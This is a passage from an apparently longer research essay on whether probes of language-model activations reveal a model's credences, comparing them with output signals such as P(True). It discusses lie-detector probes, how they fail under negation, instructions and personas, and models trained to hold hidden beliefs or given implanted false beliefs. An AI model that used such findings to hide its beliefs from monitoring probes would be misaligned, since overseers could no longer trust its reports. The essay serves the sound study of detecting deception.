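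The score may also depend on features of the dataset. If correct answers in TruthfulQA more often deny something or hedge, a score fitted to its labels can use that difference. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary sets. They did worse than chance on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, although probes trained on HaluEval scored close to 1 on it. The results for GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, are especially suspicious, because its probes had an AUROC of 0.58 on science questions but 0.73 on TruthfulQA and 0.98 on HaluEval. A model that encodes so little school science is unlikely to encode which popular beliefs are myths.

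Cho and colleagues checked for simple artifacts. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, and their probe still reached 0.93 on new paraphrases of the answers. But a paraphrased denial is usually still a denial, so the paraphrase test may not rule out a probe that detects denials. Training on several datasets at once raised the average on held-out sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models with at least a billion parameters. Those held-out sets were the three ordinary ones, so this result does not show that a probe trained only on ordinary questions would recognise misconceptions.

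Aiersilan found a similar gap on four datasets, including TruthfulQA, where methods based on repeated sampling never exceeded an AUROC of 0.54. Aiersilan attributes this to the test's design, which pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. A signal that depends only on the question gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 however well it measures uncertainty. This explains the weak results of sampling methods but not those of P(True), which evaluates a particular answer.

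The model may also have a low credence in the misconceptions that its output misreports. The best evidence for this in the paper comes from CCS, a probe that learns from coherence instead of labels. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.80 for Qwen2-7B and 0.85 for Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, while P(True) scored 0.64 and 0.53. This makes it less likely that the separation exists only because researchers fitted a probe to the labels. But CCS can pick up any feature that reverses between a statement and its negation, and it did little better than chance on the two GPT-2 models tested. Given the GPT-2 results and the poor transfer, dataset features probably account for at least part of the high scores. For the larger models, the comparison doesn't show whether the probe detects a credence that the output misreports or learned information about myths that was never a belief.

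The AUROC of 0.48 suggests that the model believes some of the misconceptions and rejects others, or that P(True) is mostly noise on these questions. If the model firmly believed the misconceptions, it would nearly always assign them a higher P(True) than the correct answers, and the AUROC would be close to 0. A sharper test would use only the questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and compare each wrong answer with the correct one.

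| What a score tracks | Expected AUROC on those questions |
|---|---|
| The model's credence | Near 0 |
| How plausible the answer sounds | Near 0 if the errors are popular ones |
| How difficult the question is | 0.5 |
| Truth, or signs that a claim is a myth | Near 1 |

If the probe and P(True) both come out near 0, neither difficulty nor truth labels can explain their agreement. Plausibility still can, because popular misconceptions sound plausible. To help rule it out, researchers can implant false beliefs specific to one model, as Slocum and colleagues did with the cakes baked at 450°F. The training documents also make the claim's wording familiar, so the test should use consequences that those documents never mention, such as how long a cake needs in the oven or what a baker whose oven only reaches 350°F should expect.

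## Disagreement caused by the probe

A probe is trained to reproduce the labels in its training set, so it uses whatever property of the activations does that best. If that property isn't the model's credence, the probe may match a confidence signal on statements like those in its training set but disagree with it on other statements. Because the probe may be wrong, such a disagreement is not enough to show something about the model, for example that the model hides what it believes.

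### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a type of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced, a small neural network trained on thousands of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. Their version read the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained it on all subjects but one and tested it on the last. Then they negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

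| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy, depending on layer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, all subjects, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get 50%. A probe that tracked truth would have stayed near 82% accuracy. If a probe ignored the "not", it would have given each statement and its negation the same score, and its accuracy would have been about 18%. The first set of probes fell between 18% and 82%, somewhat closer to 18%, even though Levinstein and Herrmann favoured the probes by keeping the best of ten for each dataset and layer.

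Unless the model is incoherent, a probe that gives high scores to both a statement and its negation is misreading at least one of them. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that coincides with truth in the training sentences, perhaps "true and contains no negation". If a probe tracks a feature like this, its disagreement with P(True) about a negated sentence is not evidence of a hidden belief.

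A probe's scores can be coherent across negation without measuring the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes, which learn from coherence instead of labels, on pairs of statements and their negations. The last-layer probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. These averages add up to about 1, as credences in a statement and its negation should, but only about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect the "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

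Retraining the probe helps to tell whether the fault lies in the probe or in the activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues trained fresh probes on each altered version of their statements. For one Llama 3.1 model, a non-linear probe separated true from false negated statements as well as it had separated the originals. They take this to mean that the earlier failure lay in the trained probes and not in the underlying representations. However, a probe trained only on negated sentences can ignore the "not" and learn the labels in reverse. Training on affirmative and negated sentences together prevents this. *Truth is Universal* (2024), which trains on both kinds, reported 94% accuracy at distinguishing simple true and false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes for Llama 3.1 8B also worked on statements joined by "and"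 and, less well, by "or". The negation failure is therefore a reason to distrust particular probes rather than probing in general.

Retraining the probe doesn't always help. When Haller and colleagues added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements, both the retrained probes and P(True) got worse. On a set of simple statements, P(True) got worse faster than either kind of probe as the text became less predictable to the model. If a retrained probe and P(True) both get worse under a new wording, the model itself probably handles that wording badly.

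### Likelihood, personas and instructions

Training on negations removes only one of the correlations between truth and other properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* rebuilt eight earlier probes and tested them on three sets of questions in which a property that usually goes with truth is paired with falsehood instead. In the first, worked examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers make a wrong answer the more likely continuation. In the second, the prompt gives the model a persona that privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

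These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements made under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Facts, negations and answers to prompts that demand falsehoods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

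On the compliance test, the first probe ranked a wrong answer above a correct one about 93% of the time, even though its training data included negations, the remedy for the earlier failure. If P(True) were higher for "(13)" but the probe scored "[11]" higher, it would be absurd to conclude that the model doubts that 7 + 6 = 13.

The last probe is the paper's own. Its perfect scores are unsurprising, because its training set included correct answers that broke an instruction. There are also probably other properties to worry about besides likelihood, persona belief and compliance. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three tests but had an AUROC of 0.17 when true and false answers both followed a role-play prompt.

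A change of setting can also affect probes and output-based measures together. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt induced the lies, the detectors did better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to have hidden beliefs, which he verified in their written reasoning. In a setting like this, a probe's failure isn't evidence that the token probabilities it disagrees with are right.

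### What labels and layers add

A probe trained on truth labels is fitted to thousands of examples of which activations go with correct answers. The model's output usually isn't adjusted using these labels, so the probe may be more accurate because of what it learned from them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be an adverb. Because these labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control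 task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes have almost the same accuracy, but the large network could have got much of its score by memorising. Control tasks are meant to detect this, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look unselective, while the paper's other tests suggested that it was selective.

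For a credence probe, the researcher could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. A stricter control keeps the real labels but shuffles them within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control to test probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning can help it recover an answer. Early activations do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling labels among activations at the same position preserves what a probe can gain from position but breaks the link between labels and individual activations. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. Shuffling truth labels within each subject would show whether a credence probe has learned more than which subjects contain mostly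 true statements. The word-based baseline of Ghosh and colleagues similarly shows whether a probe has learned more than wording.

The number of labelled examples can also affect whether a probe outperforms the model's own estimate. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studied models that generate human movement, and compared a probe that read 512 features with a simple readout of the model's own estimate. The probe overtook the readout between 52 and 100 training examples, so a researcher who tried only one training size could have reported either result. The paper therefore treats a probe's lead as evidence about the model only if the lead persists as the training set grows.

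Researchers can also overrate a probe by choosing the layer where it does best. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a probe on each one guesses at random on 100 balanced test statements. Each probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so if the results were independent, the best of the 60 would average about 62%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but researchers should still choose the layer on separate data. The best layer also depends on the criterion. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

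### Information the model does not use

A probe that passes these checks shows that the activations contain information about whether a statement is true, but the model might not use that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties of sentences that their main task doesn't require.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they aren't his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, the error-detecting probe in the Great Wall example could be accurate because it reverses what the model believes about myths.

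Several accurate probes can be trained on the same activations. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second was often more than 90% accurate. When the model chooses a wrong option, two perfect probes would disagree, although both would read the activations correctly. Calling the first probe's output the model's real belief requires evidence that the model uses the information that probe detects.

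Studies often look for evidence that a model has information it doesn't express in its answers by testing a probe on questions the model gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 74% of a set of trials that the model had answered incorrectly. The paper interprets this as information that is present but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that the model's accuracy on such trials is zero by construction. The probe's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the output probabilities lack the information, since the correct value may be a close second. If a probe and a model are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the probe will be right on 80% of the model's errors. The model will also be right on 80% of the probe's errors, so the probe's success isn't by itself evidence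 that the model has unused information.

### Different kinds of disagreement in GPT2-XL and GPT-J

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined both kinds of error. Earlier researchers had found that probes were slightly more accurate than models' outputs, and some had likened this to deception. For example, a model might give a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favours "no".

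Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-no questions based on web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowdworkers. For SciQ, they kept the correct answer and one wrong one, so every question had two options. To query a model, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, renormalizing over "true" and "false" for BoolQ and CREAK. The probe was a linear classifier trained on each dataset's correctness labels, using the final layer's activations after the question and a proposed answer.

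| Dataset and model | Queried accuracy | Probe accuracy | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was always more accurate, but an average doesn't show what happened on individual questions. Liu and colleagues therefore sorted the questions by how confident each method was and whether it was right:

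| | Query confidently wrong | Query uncertain | Query confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe confidently right | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| Probe uncertain | Confabulation | Both uncertain | Heterogeneity |
| Probe confidently wrong | Both wrong | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe's confidence is low. Heterogeneity means the probe and the model's own answers do well on different groups of questions. "Deception" covers only the cases in which both the probe and the model are confident and the probe is right. Liu and colleagues kept the word for consistency with earlier work and said they weren't claiming that the model intends to deceive.

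Most disagreements occurred when the probe, the query, or both were uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors.

To combine the methods, Liu and colleagues took a weighted average,

$$p_{\text{combined}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{query}}$$

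and chose $\lambda$ on 500 separate questions. This beat the probe in four of the six cases, so in those cases the query had information that the probe missed. They infer that the models encode some of it non-linearly. It could also matter that the probe reads the activations after a proposed answer, while the query uses the model's prediction before one.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas its queried probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. This fits the confabulation cases well, but reducing overconfidence doesn't alone make a method more accurate. If a query gives 0.95 to a wrong answer, lowering this to 0.60 improves calibration but doesn't change the answer. Accuracy changes only if the correction moves some scores across 0.5. The gap of about 20 points on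 CREAK therefore needs another explanation. The probe may have learned something from the labels that the queried probabilities didn't reflect, or the prompt may have pushed the query toward "true" or "false" regardless of the claim.

The study can't settle this because Liu and colleagues trained the probe but not the query, and used a single prompt template in each experiment. They thought that better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK. They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, which gave the output some of the help that labels had given the probe. Querying the fine-tuned model was more accurate than probing the original by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so this comparison isn't perfectly fair either, but it suggests that labels account for a large part of the probe's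 advantage.

The grid's bigger limitation for validating credence probes is that it scores both methods against truth. In the Great Wall example, the error-detecting probe's score of 0.1 and a queried probability of 0.9 would fall in the "deception" cell, even though the queried probability would match the model's credence.

Later work on newer models supports parts of the study's conclusions. "Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap" found that label-trained probes still beat the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, so the advantage wasn't limited to older models. "When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?" (2026) traces most of the gap in its true-or-false tasks to a misplaced threshold in the output. Anthropic found that asking a model to classify whether its own statements were truthful detected lies well, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Its best method,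 which also used a prompted model as the classifier, reached 0.88. None of these studies compares either method with the model's credence, so they are better evidence of how large the probe's advantage is than of what it means.

### Signs that the probe is wrong

Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.20 to "The Bank of Montreal has its headquarters in Canada", while P(True) is 0.90. Several checks that don't need an answer key can expose a faulty probe.

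The researcher can start by negating the statement. If the probe gives the negation 0.25 and P(True) gives it 0.08, the probe's two scores add up to 0.45 and those from P(True) add up to 0.98. The probe is then more likely to be the cause of the disagreement, especially if its scores are similarly incoherent on other pairs. Coherent scores wouldn't rule out the probe as the cause, though, as the CCS result shows.

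The researcher can train twenty more probes on random samples of the same training data and on neighbouring layers. If the new scores range from 0.15 to 0.85, the original score of 0.20 is weak evidence about the model's credence. If all the probes still disagree with the model's own confidence, the choice of sample or layer doesn't explain the disagreement, but the probes may all have learned the same wrong property.

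Changes that don't affect whether a statement is true can also test the probe. Putting the statement in brackets, or asking for brackets and leaving them out, shouldn't change the model's credence in a statement about where a bank has its headquarters. If the probe's output moves from 0.20 to 0.80 while P(True) stays near 0.90, the probe is responding to the format. If both move, the model itself may be sensitive to format.

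If the disagreements occur mostly in subjects missing from the probe's training data, and disappear when the probe is retrained with examples from those subjects, the original probe probably failed to generalise. This check is circular if the retraining labels come from the confidence signal.

The researcher can catch a difficulty detector by keeping the question and changing the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does this by presenting each problem twice, once with a correct intermediate answer and once with a wrong one. In the statement about the bank, the researcher could replace "Canada" with "Portugal". If P(True) falls from 0.90 to 0.05 and the probe stays at 0.20, the probe is probably scoring the question rather than the claim.

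## Disagreement caused by how token probabilities are read

A probe can pass all of these checks and still disagree with the model's token probabilities. The activations may contain information that never reaches the output and can only be recovered with internal access. Or the output may contain the same information on a shifted scale, and subtracting a constant may then remove most of the disagreement.

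### Ranking answers from inside and outside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models hold factual knowledge that they don't express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers in all their wordings, $B$ the set of plausible incorrect answers, and $S(q,a)$ the score that some method gives to answer $a$. Then

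$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages over rewordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording each.

An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gets a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one. Nobody can test every external function, so Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of the answer's wording, that probability normalized for length, and P(True), which they read from the letters "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Their internal function was a linear probe.

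They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the official answer if the model had not produced it, and had another language model judge which answers were correct. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. They did this so that the probe would learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones to the same question, instead of detecting which questions the model could answer.

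The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external function in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the models encode more factual knowledge than they express.

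One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are some of the scores for Gemma:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the wording | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
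| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it scores every answer below 0.5. P(True) gives 0.98 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". These add up to 1.96, but credences in two rival manufacturers should add up to at most 1. Neither set of numbers can be read directly as credences, and $K$ doesn't detect this because it depends only on order. A crude rule that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also get a $K$ of 1 here, so this example alone is weak evidence that the probe draws on stored knowledge.

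### A model that answers YES to everything

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems. In each, the model had to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

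The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. To look behind the answers, Villuri and colleagues used the logit margin, which is the difference between the scores (logits) the model gives to the two words before converting them to probabilities:

$$m = \text{logit}_{\text{YES}} - \text{logit}_{\text{NO}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{YES}}}{p_{\text{NO}}}$$

The renormalized probability of YES is $\sigma(m)$, so a model that has to choose the likelier word answers YES when $m$ is above 0, that is, when this probability is above 0.5.

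All 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. But valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a linear probe. Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold to the margins on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their dataset and tested it on the one left out, which raised accuracy to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, which corresponds to a YES probability of 0.95, so for this model and prompt, a YES probability of 0.90 suggests that the conclusion is invalid.

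If the model is credulous and really does have a credence of about 0.95 in every conclusion, its credences are incoherent for hundreds of pairs of conclusions. Of the 600 invalid conclusions, 527 reverse a valid one from affirmative to negative or the other way round, and the model gave both versions a probability above 0.5. Two contradictory conclusions can't both follow from consistent premises.

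Signal detection theory provides a standard vocabulary for this. Let $H$ be the rate of YES answers to valid conclusions and $F$ the rate of YES answers to invalid ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how far apart the two groups lie, and the criterion, $c$, is where the threshold falls relative to their midpoint. A model that says YES to 98% of valid and 84% of invalid conclusions has a $d'$ of about 1.05 and a $c$ of −1.5. One that says YES to 70% and 30% has the same $d'$ and a $c$ of 0. Their accuracies are 57% and 70%, although both separate the groups equally well.

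In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias a model's responses mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. Villuri and colleagues found a similar pattern across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC varied much less. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the small model's average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The order of the conclusions stayed fairly similar (rank correlation 0.79), so the examples seem to have worked mostly by moving the offset.

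The results for larger models are different:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The fitted threshold made a large difference only for the smallest model. The 8B model's free-form accuracy was low because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and restricting its replies to those two words fixed this without a new threshold. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 AUROC (computed before rounding), so at 8B the probe detected almost nothing that the margin missed.

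Villuri and colleagues regard the offset as a property of small models. The 0.6B model already had one before instruction tuning, and the 4B model didn't. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme biases toward yes or no, and that the direction depends on the model. A researcher therefore can't assume that a large model's threshold is correctly placed.

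### Telling a bad threshold from missing information

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance. As a procedure, their diagnosis works like this:

1. Compute the AUROC of the margin. If it is high, the output ranks the statements correctly and the threshold is in the wrong place. A threshold fitted on separate statements should then improve accuracy.
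2. If the margin's AUROC is near 0.5, train a probe and test it on kinds of statements that were not in its training data. If the probe's AUROC is high, the activations contain information that is missing from the output direction, the one weighted sum of activations that determines the margin.
3. If the probe's AUROC is also near 0.5, there is no information that a linear probe can find. The model may not have worked out the answer, though it could also encode it non-linearly.

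Here are three invented models that each answer YES to the same two valid and two invalid conclusions:

| | Margins, valid | Margins, invalid | Probe, valid | Probe, invalid | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0, 3.5 | 2.5, 2.0 | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 4.0, 2.0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model C | 4.0, 2.0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

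Model A has a misplaced threshold, Model B's output direction misses information that its activations contain, and Model C has no information for a linear probe to find. Moving the threshold to the median margin, 3, raises Model A's accuracy from 50% to 100% but leaves the other two at 50%.

Model A also shows how an offset affects a comparison of levels. Its renormalized probabilities are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.88, which differ from the probe's scores by 0.45 on average. Subtracting 3 from each margin changes the probabilities to 0.73, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.27 and reduces the average gap to 0.03, while the rank correlation with the probe stays at 1.

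Real models can have more than one of these faults. In Qwen3-0.6B, the threshold was the main problem, but the output direction also separated valid from invalid conclusions less well than the probe's direction did (a $d'$ of 1.72 against 2.28, or 75% as high). In the 4B model, the two directions separated them equally well.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* argues that errors often occur because information is missing from the output direction. In late layers, its probes for the correct option read directions nearly perpendicular to those read by its probes for the model's choice. On TruthfulQA, the probe for the correct option was about 20 percentage points more accurate than either of the two main models. On four of the five knowledge benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science and medicine, the difference was less than 1 point.

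Some of these larger gaps could still come from something like a misplaced threshold. In BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, "undetermined" is the right answer about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38–51%. A general bias against that option would produce this pattern, and adding a constant to the option's score might close much of the gap. The paper compares its method with two other ways of altering activations or decoding, but neither makes this correction.

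### Mazes, letter labels and the look of an answer

An invalid conclusion can sound wrong on its own, so a probe might succeed even if the model never compared the conclusion with the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises. The probe's AUROC dropped from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its signal came from the conclusions themselves. When the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of two things, AUROC dropped from 0.915 to 0.592, which is better evidence that the model had made the comparison.

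A maze task is meant to eliminate such cues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. Every false position is the true endpoint of another series of the same length, so the claim alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe that saw only the claim scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

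| Maze length | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer mazes, there was little for either measure to find. This is reassuring, because a method that found hidden knowledge everywhere would be useless. The shorter mazes fit the paper's main argument less well. The probe beat the margin by 0.118, more than in the logic task, and the margin was not far above chance. So on the task with the best controls, the output direction captured less than half of the probe's improvement over chance. In the 1.7B model, the margin's AUROC was 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

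Answer labels can cause a worse error than an offset. In some prompts, Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. No threshold can fix this, but reversing the sign would give 0.97. The model had apparently computed the right answer but attached it to the wrong letter. A researcher comparing this margin with an accurate probe would find a strong negative correlation and might conclude that the model was hiding what it believed. Repeating the test with the letters swapped, or with words, would expose the mistake.

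Villuri and colleagues also examined the more common design, in which the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They compared the probe with ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. With keyword-based correctness labels, the AUROC on new kinds of problems was 0.870 for the features and 0.856 for the probe. With more careful labels, the features beat the probe by 12 to 13 points in the 4B model. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without the activations.

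Other studies have found that simple output measures can perform about as well as probes. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested models that write computer code. In one model, a probe for correctness scored 0.842 and the entropy of the output tokens scored 0.838. In another, the probe scored 0.677 and log-probability scored 0.703. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe scored 0.033 higher than a fitted entropy measure, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

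### Why a misplaced threshold does not refute hidden knowledge

The offset that Villuri and colleagues discovered can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. $K$ compares answers to the same question, so adding any constant $b$ to their scores leaves it unchanged:

$$S(q,a) + b > S(q,a') + b \iff S(q,a) > S(q,a')$$

This holds even if $b$ differs for every question. If P(True) is far too high for every answer about the Volvo B58, its $K$ for that question is still 5/8, unless rounding creates ties.

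The tasks also differ. In the logic problems, the model judges a conclusion using only information in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues asked about obscure facts that the model had to recall. An 8B model's output could match its logical judgments almost perfectly and still fail to express many of the facts it has stored. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) suggests that the choice of comparison matters as well. Early in a model's reasoning, activations could separate two answers to the same question, but across questions they added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. A measure that pools all questions can therefore miss the kind of information that $K$ detects.

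The letter labels are a more serious problem for *Inside-Out*, because its P(True) was the probability of "A" against "B". P(True) was the best external function in every case, so the models can't have consistently reversed the letters. But a weaker form of the same confusion could have lowered P(True)'s $K$, and might explain some of the difference between Gemma and Llama. Using the probabilities of "True" and "False" instead, or averaging over both assignments of the letters, would test this.

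Training on labels may also have helped the probe. It may have learned to recognise likely answers, since its correct examples were the model's top answers and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe's top-ranked answer was often one the model almost never produced. A baseline using visible features of the answers would help check this.

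A better prompt might elicit some of the missing knowledge without a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Inside-Out*, suggests that in the right context a model may be able to recall facts that seem accessible only through its internals. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but couldn't reliably recall 25–33% without reasoning first.

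In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that giving 16 open models only the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers with at least two tokens. The token is a hint, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model knew it. But the result shows how a low probability on the first token can make a familiar answer improbable. A probe's disagreement with the probability of an answer's wording is therefore weak evidence that the model would reject the answer if asked about it.

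The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither establishes how much information would remain hidden from the best possible reading of the output.

### Correcting the offset before comparing levels

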